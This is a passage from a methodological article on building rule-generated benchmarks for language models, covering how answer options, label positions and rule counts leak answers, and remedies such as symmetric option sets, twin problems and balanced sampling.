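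With reasoning switched on, the models suggested about 52% of the human-written distractors. This rose to 56% for DeepSeek when the prompt included the right answer. It is hard to judge quality from these figures because a question can have more than three plausible wrong answers. In 30 questions with poor matches, DeepSeek had generated and then discarded about one plausible distractor per question. Zengaffinen and colleagues conclude that the models' main weaknesses are finding the right answer and choosing among candidate distractors.

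The most serious failure is a distractor that is actually correct. DeepSeek produced 0.39 of these per question without reasoning and 0.02 with it. Even the lower rate would put about 20 in a benchmark of 1,000 questions. In a rule-generated benchmark, the program already has the answer key, so it can catch them.

It is less clear how well models can work out the result of a given mistake. When Zengaffinen and colleagues described an error to DeepSeek, 92% of its answers were consistent with the description. But when Chen and colleagues described mistakes to three other large models, the models predicted the student's answer only 47.5% of the time on average. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, since Zengaffinen and colleagues accepted any reasonable interpretation of the error, while Chen and colleagues accepted only the answer their program computed. Short descriptions evidently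 leave room for interpretation, as only 62% of DeepSeek's answers matched the human-written distractor for the same error. A builder can avoid this problem by having the model suggest mistakes and a program compute the resulting answers.

Options that nobody computes or checks can make a benchmark harder for the wrong reason. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) compared MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, with MMLU-Pro, a revised version with extra distractors written by language models. Ten models' average accuracy fell from 79% to 63%, as the revision intended. But the share of questions with implausible distractors also rose, from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how an atomic number changes. The right answer is "zero", but a model had added the distractor "does not change", which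 means the same thing.

If models chose the answer marked wrong half the time when a question had two right answers, the additional 12% of such questions would account for about six of the 16 points. Much of the rest may come from MMLU-Pro's harder questions and larger number of options. The error rates are also uncertain because they rely on judgments by language models, which agreed only moderately with people. Still, an extra right answer is a serious defect, and these rates are high enough to justify checking every model-written option.

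Asking a model to repair bad items isn't reliable either. Balepur and colleagues had three models rewrite questions from another benchmark, TruthfulQA, and told them which errors to fix. The share of questions with at least two errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new error.

### "None of the above"

Some builders use "none of the above" as an option, though the education guidelines that Balepur and colleagues use advise against it. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) puts it into existing benchmarks automatically, replacing one randomly chosen option in each question. If a question has N options, this removes the key in one out of N cases, and "none of the above" becomes the right answer. If it were added as an extra option instead, it would never be right and models could safely ignore it.

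The program leaves a question unchanged if the question asks for the *best* answer and several options are acceptable. If the program removed the best option, the second best would become the correct answer, and "none of the above" would be wrong. Most arithmetic items don't have this problem because each option is either right or wrong. But if an item has a second right option that nobody noticed, that option stays in the list when the program removes the key, and "none of the above" is again wrong.

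The change lowered the scores of 18 open-weight models by an average of 12.1 points, with losses from 7.2 to 19.7. The models lost 1.4 to 14.6 points on a smaller group of benchmarks where they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Elhady and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to notice that no option is right than to recognize a right one.

Liu, Weng and colleagues object that "none of the above" makes a model check more options but doesn't make the logic harder, since the task is still to select one of them. The objection is fair if the aim is to test more complicated reasoning. In their test on 6,235 exam questions, twelve newer models lost less than 2.5 points, and two of them gained slightly. But the test replaced the right answer with "none of the above" every time, so a model that always chose that option would have scored 100%. *WiCkeD*'s version is a better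 test because it usually keeps the right answer in the list.

"None of the above" can still be useful because, without it, the options can reveal a model's mistake. Suppose that, in the item about 7, a model reverses before adding and gets 44. If the options are 71, 17, 41 and 2, the absence of 44 shows that the result is wrong. If "none of the above" replaces 2, a wrong option, the model picks it and loses the point, as it should. But if it replaces 71, the correct answer, the same mistake earns the point. A builder who uses this option should therefore separately report accuracy on the items where it is the key, and compare that with free-response accuracy on the same problems.

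## How the set of options can give the answer away

The options together can reveal the correct answer even when each distractor is plausible on its own. Suppose the correct answer is 71 and the distractors are the near misses 72, 61 and 17. Among the four options, the most common first digit is 7 and the most common last digit is 1, and only 71 has both. Someone who hasn't seen the problem can therefore find the answer by picking the option that most resembles the others.

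The item-writing guide from NBME, an American organization that produces medical exams, calls this flaw "convergence". It arises when writers make the distractors by varying the right answer. A program that makes near-miss distractors does the same, so it can repeat the flaw in every item.

### Why near-miss options point to the key

Suppose the answer to a visual puzzle is a tile with two red triangles, and each of four distractors changes a different feature:

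| Option | Shape | Color | Rotation | Count | Total differences from the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | triangle | red | 0° | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong shape | square | red | 0° | 2 | 7 |
| Wrong color | triangle | blue | 0° | 2 | 7 |
| Wrong rotation | triangle | red | 90° | 2 | 7 |
| Wrong count | triangle | red | 0° | 3 | 7 |

The key differs from each of the four distractors in one feature, for a total of 4 differences. Each distractor differs from the key in one feature and from each of the other three distractors in two, for a total of 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. On every feature, four of the five tiles have the key's value. A model that picks the tile with the most common shape, color, rotation and count therefore scores 100% without looking at the puzzle, compared with 20% by chance.

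Choosing other features to change doesn't help. If every distractor differs from the key in exactly one feature, the key's total equals the number of distractors. Any two different options differ in at least one feature, so no distractor can have a smaller total. A distractor can tie with the key only when all the distractors change the same feature, as in five tiles that are identical except for their color. Such a set hides the key, but it also reveals that only the color matters.

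The matrix puzzles in Medeiros's benchmark probably have this flaw. The program cycles through four violations, one for each feature in the table. If every puzzle gets all four, the pattern applies to all 600 matrix puzzles. When a rotation makes no visible difference, that distractor looks the same as the key, and the guesser has to choose between the two. This is an inference from the method description, since Medeiros reports no test with the options alone.

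The flaw would also distort a comparison that Medeiros recommends. Each puzzle has a free-response version, in which the model draws the solution, and the gap between the multiple-choice and free-response scores is meant to identify models that can recognize a solution but not construct one. A model that can do neither would produce the same gap by picking the most typical tile.

### An early benchmark with this flaw

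*Regulation Using Large Language Models to Generate Synthetic Data*, by Shin, Lee and colleagues, describes MC-LARC, a benchmark in which a model benefited from such cues. They took 400 colored-grid puzzles with written descriptions of their rules and had ChatGPT4 make four distractors from each description. The model being tested had to choose the right description from the five. ChatGPT4V got 75.8% right with the grids and 64.6% without them. The second figure is an *options-only baseline*, the accuracy of a guesser that sees the options but not the problem. It should have been about 20% if the options contained no cues.

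In one puzzle, the rule is to find the empty areas inside the green pattern in the input and fill them with yellow. Each distractor changes one word: "grey" for "green", "output" for "input", "full" for "empty" or "brown" for "yellow". The options have the same structure as the five tiles. When Shin and colleagues asked for explanations, the model wrote that it preferred the option with the most repeated wording.

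It also ruled out options that contradicted themselves. In another puzzle, the key assigns colors to four bars according to their height. Three of the distractors give the shortest bar two different colors, which leaves only the key and one other option.

ChatGPT4 had instructions to match the key's length, use the same opening words and stick to suitable vocabulary. These precautions are sensible, but they don't prevent convergence. Even the set of options that Shin and colleagues present as a good example has a cue. The right answer is to complete a 3 × 3 square in orange, and the distractors are 3 × 3 in pink, 5 × 5 in gray, 4 × 4 in blue and 2 × 2 in red. Only 3 × 3 appears twice, so a guesser can narrow the five options to two.

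The 64.6% may also have other causes. The original descriptions were public, so the model may have memorized some of them. Its explanations also may not reflect how it chose its answers.

### A symmetric set of options

A builder can remove the majority cue by making every value equally common. One way is to choose three features, take the right value and one wrong value for each, and use all 2³ = 8 combinations:

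| Shape | Color | Count | Differences from the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| triangle | red | 2 | 0 (key) |
| square | red | 2 | 1 |
| triangle | blue | 2 | 1 |
| triangle | red | 3 | 1 |
| square | blue | 2 | 2 |
| square | red | 3 | 2 |
| triangle | blue | 3 | 2 |
| square | blue | 3 | 3 |

Each value appears in four options. The key's total of shared features is 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 12. Every other option has the same total, because swapping triangles with squares, red with blue or 2 with 3 gives the same eight options. Counting shared features therefore can't identify the key, and the chance level is 12.5%.

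The drawback of the symmetric set is that half of its options are wrong in two or three features, which makes them easier to reject. A model that works out only the shape can rule out four options and score 25%, and one that works out the shape and the color scores 50%. In the near-miss set of five, working out the shape rules out only one option. But the symmetric set still requires all three features for a perfect score, and a model can't replace any of them with a guess based on resemblance.

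If eight options are too many, the builder can keep the key and the three options that differ from it in two features. Each feature value then appears in two options, and every option differs from every other in two features. However, any two features now identify the key, so a model could ignore the count and still score 100%.

Symmetry also fails if some values are right more often than others. Suppose that the number of shapes in a matrix puzzle usually grows from left to right and the missing tile is in the last column. The higher count will then be right more often than the lower one. If a guesser can pick the right value two-thirds of the time for each of the three features, and the features are independent, its accuracy is

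(2/3)³ = 8/27

or about 30%, more than twice the chance level. To prevent this, the generator can work answer first. It draws two values for each feature, picks one of the eight combinations at random as the key, and then builds a puzzle with that answer. If it has to work problem first, the builder can discard items until, for every pair of values, each is right equally often.

The same idea works for error-based distractors. In the item about 7, the model can add 3 or leave it out, and can reverse the digits or not. Combining these gives four options:

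| | Digits reversed | Digits not reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 added | 71 | 17 |
| 3 not added | 41 | 14 |

Counting mistakes doesn't help a guesser, because each mistake appears in two options. Comparing digits doesn't help either, because each option differs from the other three in a total of five digits. But a guesser who knows the rules can rule out 41 as the answer.

### When the rules exclude some options

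Every key is a two-digit number made by reversing an odd number, so it starts with an odd digit and 41 can't be right.

The earlier error-based options, 71, 17, 41 and 2, are worse. The same rule eliminates both 41 and 2, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. A guesser can always rule out these two types of distractor, not only when the number is 7. Leaving out the addition always gives an even number, and so does adding before doubling. Reversing an even number gives a result that either starts with an even digit or, if the number ended in zero, has too few digits.

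The remaining distractor, which leaves out the reversal, is sometimes excluded too. Starting from 9, the options are 12, 21, 81 and 42, and only 12 starts with an odd digit. After removing the five starting numbers for which the reversal changes nothing, 40 are left. For 20 of them the guesser has two options to choose from, and for the other 20 it has only the key. Its average accuracy is

(20 × 50% + 20 × 100%) / 40 = 75%

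even though every distractor comes from a realistic mistake.

The best remedy is to choose mistakes whose results share the keys' obvious properties. For example, subtracting 3 instead of adding it also gives an odd number. For 7 the result is 11, which could be a key. A program can check each distractor for properties that all the keys share, such as the number of digits, an odd first digit or a positive sign.

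The builder can also vary the steps, so that some items add 3 and others add 4. Then the options alone don't show which first digits are possible. But a model that reads "add 3" can still use the rule about odd numbers. This shortcut is mathematically correct but skips most of the calculation, so the builder has to decide whether to allow it.

Logical items can have a similar leak when some of the options cover every possibility. NBME gives the example of a question about a drug's effect with the options "a decrease in urine potassium", "an increase" and "no change", and two options about other things. One of the first three must be true, so a test-taker can ignore the other two.

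The earlier item about Bob has the options "Bob is green", "Bob is kind", "Ann is rough" and "Bob is not green". If the generator always adds the opposite of the key, the key is always one of the two opposites, and guessing between them scores 50%. The builder could instead use two pairs of opposites:

- Bob is green.
- Bob is not green.
- Bob is kind.
- Bob is not kind.

Only the first must be true, because we can't tell from the text whether Bob is kind. But under the closed-world assumption, "Bob is not kind" would also be right. The correct answer should also be a negative statement in half of the items. Otherwise, a guesser can rule out both options that contain "not".

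### Working out the missing problem

A determined guesser can sometimes reconstruct the problem from the options. Suppose the options are 71, 17, 41 and 2, and the guesser has the steps and the three mistakes used to make the wrong options, but not the starting number. If 71 is the correct answer, the starting number is 7, and the mistakes give 17, 41 and 2, which are the other three options. If 17 were correct, the starting number would be 34, and the mistakes would give 71, 86 and 47, which don't match. Neither 41 nor 2 produces a match either, so the guesser can pick 71.

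This takes more work than solving the item, so it hardly avoids reasoning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, make a similar point about existing benchmarks. They gave 12 models only the options of 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks that weren't rule-generated. Every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of the grade-school science questions right.

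They then read 180 of the models' reasoning traces for the science questions. In some, the model relied on superficial cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, rejected options that were false in themselves, noticed what the options had in common or guessed the missing question. The guessed question had the same meaning as the original 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, but only 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success without the question doesn't always mean the benchmark or the model is flawed. They can't rule out that the models had seen the questions before, but none of the guesses matched the original wording exactly.

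The conclusion is reasonable for science questions, where knowing that spiders don't eat grass is part of what the test measures. It is less reassuring for rule-generated benchmarks. Models have no facts to recall about 71 or 17, so a high options-only baseline probably means that the generator has left a cue in the options, unless the models know the rules well enough to reconstruct the problems.

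One of their examples also shows how a small change can remove a cue. The question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the options, picked the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model no longer got it right.

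### Positions, labels and worked examples

The key's position is the easiest cue to create by accident. If the program writes the key first and the builder forgets to shuffle the options, answering A every time scores 100%. Random shuffling spreads the keys roughly evenly across the positions. The builder can also make the split exact. With 1,000 four-option items, this means putting 250 keys in each position, so that always choosing the same letter scores 25%.

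Shuffling the options doesn't hide their rank by size. If the distractors are always the key minus 10, minus 1 and plus 1, as in 61, 70 and 72 for the key 71, then the key is always the third-smallest number. The generator should vary how many distractors are larger than the key.

Models can also pick up patterns from the worked examples that often come before a test item. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) studied this in *ABCD* with NonsenseQA, which has 1,000 meaningless items. Each question is five to twenty random words, with four options of one to six random words each. A program picks one option at random as the key. Before each item, the model sees five other such questions with their answers. With nothing to reason about, it should score about 25%.

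With the keys in their original random positions, all 13 models scored about 25%. Nowak and colleagues then put the key in the same position in all five examples and the test item, so that if B was right in the examples, it was right in the item too. They repeated this for each position, and some models' median accuracy rose above 95%. GPT-OSS mentioned the examples' answers in its reasoning. Qwen3-8B didn't mention them but consistently scored above 50%. Gemma-3-27B was among the models least able to use the pattern, but its median was still about 50%.

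Choosing B after five examples with the answer B is a sensible response to a meaningless question, and the experimenters had put the pattern there. The scores show that models notice the pattern, but not that they would prefer it to an answer they had worked out. They also show why balanced positions are useful. If the correct answers to the test items are spread evenly across positions, a model that copies the most common position in the examples gains nothing on average.

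Nowak and colleagues recommend replacing the letters A to D with identical dashes and asking the model to write out the full text of its answer. A small language model then finds the option closest in meaning to that answer. Under this procedure, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25% on NonsenseQA even when the keys were moved. Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B stayed well above that. Writing out the answer made more difference than removing the letters.

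On five ordinary benchmarks, the procedure cut the variance in accuracy between key positions to about a third on average. The variance fell by almost 90% on CommonsenseQA but hardly changed on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question.

A rule-generated benchmark can use the dashes and the full answers, but it shouldn't match answers by similarity of meaning. Near-miss options are worded almost identically, and a program that compares meanings might not distinguish "Color the square red" from "Color the square blue". The builder already has every option in a standard form, so the scorer can look for an exact match.

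### Solving the item from its options

Even when nothing in the options hints at the correct answer, they can change what the item tests, because the model can check each option instead of solving the problem. Suppose the question is which starting number gives 71 after doubling it, adding 3 and reversing the digits. In free response, the model has to undo the steps, starting with the last. With the options 7, 9, 16 and 34, it can run each number through the steps until one gives 71.

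How much work a solver saves by checking the options depends on the type of problem. Differentiating four proposed answers is usually much easier than finding an integral, and checking a finished route is easier than finding one. In the original item, which asks for the result of starting with 7, the options save almost no work because checking 71 takes as many steps as computing it.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured the effect of options across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They tested models with the question alone, the options alone, both together, and the question first with the options added after the model had answered. To separate the benefit of options from lucky guesses, they used a measure that can be written as

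E = M − [F + (1 − F)/k]

where M is the multiple-choice accuracy, F is the free-response accuracy on the same questions, and k is the number of options. The part in brackets is the score of a model that solves what it can without the options and guesses the rest. If a model gets 60% in free response, it should get 60% + 40%/4 = 70% with four options. If it gets 85%, then E is 15 percentage points.

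The large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do significantly better than they did in free response, and most of the best open-weight reasoning models gained more than any non-reasoning model. Options can also help by clarifying an ambiguous question or showing the required format, so a positive E doesn't prove that a model worked backwards from them.

A model may also compute a slightly wrong answer and pick the nearest option. Raman and colleagues looked at questions that a model got wrong in free response but right with options. For the five reasoning models they list, the right option was the one nearest to the model's own answer in only 21% to 31% of cases, about what one would expect with four options if nearness played no part. For a few non-reasoning models, the figure was above 80%.

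One remedy is to show the options only after the model has answered. This works reasonably well for models that can be limited to a single letter in the second step, but a reasoning model starts reasoning again once it sees the options. Raman and colleagues turned reasoning off for that step in Qwen3 models, which allow this. The models then scored lower than when they saw the options from the start, even when a question counted as correct if either the free response or the chosen option was right. This is good evidence that reasoning about the options had helped. In a rule-generated benchmark, the second step is often unnecessary because the scorer can compare the free response directly with the key.

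Raman and colleagues found that making the distractors harder didn't reliably reduce how much models benefited from seeing the options, and for some models it increased the benefit. One reason may be that, as in near-miss sets, distractors closer to the key also contain more information about it.

The 2026 conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to the mistake it made. This matters when each distractor is based on a particular error. For example, a model that gets 44 by reversing before adding may pick 41 because it is the closest option, and the builder will conclude that the model forgot to add 3. The model's wrong answers in free response are a safer guide.

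## Shortcuts inside the problem

Even without answer options, the text of a free-response item can give the answer away. In logic items, counting the rules can be enough to guess it.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Suppose an item says that Alice is big and asks whether she is green. Each of its rules connects two of the adjectives "big", "rough" and "green", so there are six possible rules, such as "If big, then rough". Alice is green if the item includes "If big, then green", or if it includes both "If big, then rough" and "If rough, then green". Otherwise the answer is "false", under the closed-world assumption. If the generator picks the rules at random, the share of true items depends on how many it picks:

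| Number of rules | Possible sets of rules | Sets that make Alice green | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

If each number of rules is equally common, always answering "true" scores 62%. Answering "false" when a problem has one or two rules and "true" when it has three or more scores 79%, without reading any of the rules.

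The share rises because a new rule can complete a proof but can't break one. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Zhang and colleagues, whose SimpleLogic problems are larger versions of this item, argue that the pattern will therefore appear in any set of such problems that nobody has deliberately built to avoid it. They found it in all three of their sampling methods, though its exact shape differed. (Some systems of logic lack the property. With a rule like "If nothing shows that Alice is rough, then she is green", adding a fact can undo a conclusion.)

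The number of facts works the same way, since a fact is a rule without conditions. The length of the rules works in the opposite direction, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a "branching factor":

(facts + adjectives in all the rules) / (facts + rules)

The higher it is, the less often the answer is "true".

Arithmetic items can have the same weakness. Suppose the only operations are doubling and adding 3, and the question is whether the result is above 50. Items with more steps will more often have the answer "yes", because both operations make a positive number larger. Including an operation that can make a number smaller, such as reversing its digits, weakens the pattern.

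### A model that learned the patterns

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model would pick up such patterns in training. They used BERT, a small language model that reads a text and, in this case, labels it true or false. One version learned from Rule-Priority problems, which start from the rules, and another from Label-Priority problems, which start from the answers. Each set had 80,000 problems for every depth from 0 to 6, or 560,000 in all, part of which they kept for testing. The table gives the accuracy in percent:

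| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Both versions did almost perfectly on new problems from their own generator, but at depth 6 the Rule-Priority version was barely better than chance on Label-Priority problems. The Label-Priority version's accuracy on Rule-Priority problems was only 66.9% at depth 1 and was lowest at depth 2.

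Its accuracy then rose again with depth, which one wouldn't expect from a model that runs out of reasoning steps. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning in Transformers*. They noticed that deeper problems are more often false, and that a related model trained on Label-Priority problems answered "false" too often. If BERT had the same habit, that would explain its recovery.

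Training on both sets together didn't solve the problem. The model trained on both scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new problems from the mixture. Zhang and colleagues then changed Label-Priority slightly, so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs, and accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%.

BERT was not too small for the task. Zhang and colleagues also set its parameters by hand so that it carries out the correct procedure. The first layer turns the text into facts and rules, each later layer applies all the rules once, and the last layer also reads off the answer. With BERT's 12 layers, this version solves every SimpleLogic problem of up to ten steps. The right procedure was therefore available, and the training data covered the whole space of problems, but training arrived at something else. (That a good set of parameters exists doesn't mean that training could easily find it.)

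### Balancing one count, then several

Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT had relied on the number of rules by making that number useless for guessing the answer. The obvious way to do this is to discard surplus problems with the more common answer, which leaves 339 of the 2,322 Rule-Priority problems with 80 rules.

Doing this separately for each number of rules creates a new imbalance. Problems with 38 rules were already split almost evenly, so 6,822 of the 6,860 would be kept. They would go from three times as common as problems with 80 rules to 20 times as common, and the set would contain hardly any large problems.

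In the balanced set, therefore, half of the problems with each number of rules must be true, and each number of rules must be as common as it was before balancing. To meet the second condition, the builder has to keep the same fraction of problems from every group, and the most lopsided group limits that fraction. If only one in seven problems with 80 rules can be kept, then only one in seven with 38 rules can be kept too, and the builder has to generate at least seven times as many problems as the finished set needs.

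BERT trained on ordinary Rule-Priority problems did worse on the balanced set, where its accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. Since the balanced problems came from the same generator, this is good evidence that the model had used the number of rules, or something correlated with it, such as the share of true answers among large problems. Training on balanced problems raised accuracy on Label-Priority problems of depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, and from 50.0% to 57.2% in Enström and colleagues' replication. Most of the errors remained in both cases, so the number of rules was only one of the patterns involved.

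Removing several patterns at once quickly becomes impractical. Removing the pattern in the number of facts required generating 5.5 times as much data as the finished set. This rose to 20 times when the branching factor was added, and to 55.6 times when the number of rules was added as well.

Other features would show this growth too, because the share of true problems in a group is an average over its subgroups. Whenever a builder splits a lopsided group, at least one part is at least as lopsided as the whole, and usually some are more so. The three factors are also minimums, because each describes a single combination of values. The most lopsided combination, which may be a different one, determines how much data the whole set needs. Splitting also makes the groups very small. With 30 possible numbers of facts and 120 possible numbers of rules, 560,000 problems average about 156 per combination.

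Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can remove all such patterns, partly because nobody can list them. Their argument is convincing when a builder draws problems at random and discards some, but a builder can do better by constructing the problems differently.

### Twin problems with opposite answers

One method is to make problems in pairs that are almost identical but have opposite answers. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, did this for satisfiability problems. Such a problem is a list of conditions, called clauses, and the question is whether all of them can be true together. A clause joins several *literals* with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation, as in "p or not q or r". Their generator makes a pair as follows:

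1. It draws a few variables at random, negates each with a probability of one half, and joins them into a clause.
2. It adds the clause to the list and asks a solver whether all the clauses can still be true together. If they can, it goes back to step 1.
3. When a clause makes this impossible, the list becomes the unsatisfiable twin.
4. It copies the list and negates one literal in the last clause. The copy is the satisfiable twin.

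Flipping any one literal in the final clause always makes the list satisfiable again. Before the generator added that clause, some choice of truth values satisfied all the earlier clauses. That choice must make every literal in the final clause false, or the list would still be satisfiable. Flipping one of those literals makes the final clause true, so the same choice now satisfies the whole list.

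In English, a very small pair might be:

- Alice is big. If Alice is big, then she is rough. Alice is not rough.
- Alice is big. If Alice is big, then she is rough. Alice is rough.

The first set of statements contradicts itself and the second doesn't.

Twins remove every cue that has the same value in both members of a pair. A guesser that looks only at the number of variables, the number of clauses or their lengths has to give both twins the same answer, so it gets exactly one right and scores 50%. This holds for any combination of such cues, including ones the builder never thought of, which balancing couldn't cover. The number of negations differs by one between twins, but it is equally likely to go up or down.

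The results suggest that this worked. The problems had 40 variables and about 1,000 literals, and an ordinary neural network couldn't get above 50% even on the problems it was trained on. A network that Selsam and colleagues designed for the task reached 85%. For 70% of the satisfiable problems, they could also read a complete solution from its internal state, which is much better evidence than the score alone that the network was solving the problems.

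The edit can still give the answer away. Suppose the item is "Start with 7. Double it, add 3, reverse the digits. Does the result begin with an odd digit?" The result is 71, so the answer is "yes". Changing "add 3" to "add 4" gives 14, then 18, then 81, so the answer is "no". These twins differ in one character, but a model can answer both just by checking whether the number added is odd.

The builder should therefore choose the place and direction of the edit at random. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), which trains models on generated logic problems, does this for its unprovable statements. The generator picks one of the starting facts or rules in the proof with equal probability and corrupts it. When the corruption adds or removes a negation, that choice is random too. A corrupted rule may still stand out, for example because it has a condition that nothing else in the problem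 mentions. Distracting premises with similar features can hide it.

A second limitation is that twins are an unusual sample. In Selsam and colleagues' pairs, a single clause always decides the answer, which isn't true of most problems. In *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) built contradictions from chains of sentences such as "Every artist is a beekeeper", and made consistent twins by reversing one sentence, here to "Every beekeeper is an artist". The two versions use the same words. RoBERTa, trained on chains of two to six sentences, got 96% right on chains of up to ten, but only 54% on random problems in the same language. It had learned something that carried over to longer chains, but not a general method for finding contradictions.

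### Sampling where half the problems are satisfiable

A builder can also draw problems only from the region where a count is a poor predictor of the answer. In random 3-SAT, every clause has exactly three literals. Adding a clause can only rule out solutions, so problems with more clauses are less often satisfiable.

With 20 variables, there are about a million ways to assign truth values, and a random clause rules out one in eight of them. After 120 clauses, the average number of solutions left is

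2²⁰ × (7/8)¹²⁰ ≈ 0.12

so at most 12% of these problems can be satisfiable. With few clauses, nearly all of them are. For large problems, the change happens at about 4.26 clauses per variable. Problems near that point also tend to be the hardest, since they have neither an abundance of solutions nor an obvious contradiction. In small problems the change is more gradual and its midpoint can lie elsewhere, so the builder should measure it with a solver.

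Richardson and Sabharwal (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, generated most of their problems in the region where 40% to 60% are satisfiable, then translated them into English rules. They compared three training sets for T5, a language model of the time, using problems with ten variables. T5 got 86.4% of hard problems right when trained on problems near the 50% midpoint, 78.7% when the training problems came from a wide range, and 77.1% when they came only from the easy extremes. Careless random sampling was therefore hardly better than choosing easy problems on purpose.

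They also made a harder test in the style of RuleTaker. T5 trained on the original RuleTaker data scored 97.5% on the original test and 57.7% on the new one, where always giving the same answer scores 50%. Shortcuts explain only part of the drop. A solver could handle more than half of RuleTaker's problems without backtracking or trial assumptions, so the model had never had to learn the kind of search the new problems require.

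Sampling near the midpoint largely removes the clause count as a cue, although if 40% to 60% of the problems are satisfiable, a guesser who knows the exact rates could still reach 60% accuracy. Cues unrelated to the count remain. For example, if nearly all the literals in a problem are positive, setting every variable to true will satisfy nearly every clause.

It also doesn't guarantee that individual problems are hard. Schlegel and colleagues adjusted their generators so that about half of the random problems were satisfiable, but many of the contradictions were trivial. Depending on the language, between 29% and 86% of them had proofs of 12 lines or fewer. A contradiction involved 3.5 sentences on average in problems with 15 to 30 sentences, and only 3.6 in problems with 30 to 45. The models recognized contradictions with long proofs about 25 percentage points less often than those with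 short ones. Sentences that link only two nouns probably form short contradictions more easily than three-literal clauses do, so this may be less of a problem in random 3-SAT.

Filtering out contradictions with short proofs can create another pattern. When Schlegel and colleagues trained models only on contradictions with long proofs, the models became much better at recognizing those and worse at recognizing ones with short proofs. In one of the languages, accuracy on contradictions with short proofs fell from 99% to 33%. A builder should include a range of proof lengths and report the results for each.

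### Controlling the labels for each set of rules

A third approach leaves the rules as they are and chooses the questions carefully. *ROBUSTLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) uses problems with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". Its rules and statements can contain negation, which SimpleLogic's can't. If the rules prove that Charlie is round, then "Charlie is round" is true and "Charlie is not round" is false, so the generator can include equal numbers of questions with true and false answers for every set of rules. The generator can't produce "unknown" answers in the same way, so it creates more sets of rules than it needs and discards those with a skewed mix of answers.

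They then checked seven counts, including the numbers of facts, rules and negations, and found no significant relation between any of them and the answer. As in RuleTaker, fixing the mix of answers for each set of rules takes much less work than balancing the counts one by one.

This still leaves any cue a model can find by comparing the question with the rules. Suppose every statement is either true or false and one rule ends in "then Gary is kind". A model can answer "true" to "Gary is kind" and "false" to "Gary is not kind" without checking whether the rule's conditions hold.

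Sanyal and colleagues also tested whether count shortcuts explain why models reason unreliably. They made small changes to problems, such as turning "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall" into "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall and round". Unless Charlie is known to be round, the answer changes from "true" to "unknown". RoBERTa scored almost perfectly on new problems from the generator that made its training data but only 0.47 on the changed ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy on the different answers. Three computer science students scored 0.88 on a small sample.

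Next, they removed all "unknown" questions from training and testing, so that every set of rules had exactly as many true questions as false ones. RoBERTa's score rose to 0.83. Part of the rise must come from having two possible answers instead of three. Across this test and another that rewrites rules in equivalent forms, the model still averaged about 15 points below its score on ordinary problems. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that statistical patterns aren't the only cause of the failures. That conclusion is sound for counts, but they go too far in saying that the model had no statistical cue left to learn, because a cue like the one about Gary would have remained.

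### How far these results apply to current models

All of these experiments used small models trained on thousands of problems from the same generator, with the answers attached. BERT could learn that the answer to a problem with 80 rules is usually "true" because it had seen many such problems. A current model normally gets one problem at a time without answers, so it can't learn this pattern from the test. It could still have learned the pattern in training if its developer used the generator's output.

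BERT also had to answer immediately, whereas current reasoning models write out intermediate steps. Enström and colleagues found that writing out steps doesn't automatically help. They trained BART, a model of similar size that can produce text, to write a whole proof before its answer. The version trained on Rule-Priority problems scored 84.5% on problems of that type and 75.2% on Label-Priority problems. They trained another version to choose one rule at a time, while an ordinary program applied the rule and updated the list of facts. That system scored above 99.8% on every set, whichever set it was trained on. However, the program did part of the work by keeping track of what had already been proved.

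Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, got a similar result without such a program. They trained small models to write out a search for a solution to 3-SAT problems, including the assumptions and the backtracking. They sampled problems in three ways, one of which made pairs of problems that differ in a single literal. Models trained on problems from any one of these methods answered at least 99% of the test problems correctly for all three. But accuracy dropped sharply when the problems had more variables than those in training. The written steps were also less reliable than the answers. In one case, 99.8% of the answers were right but only 86% of the solutions were free of errors.

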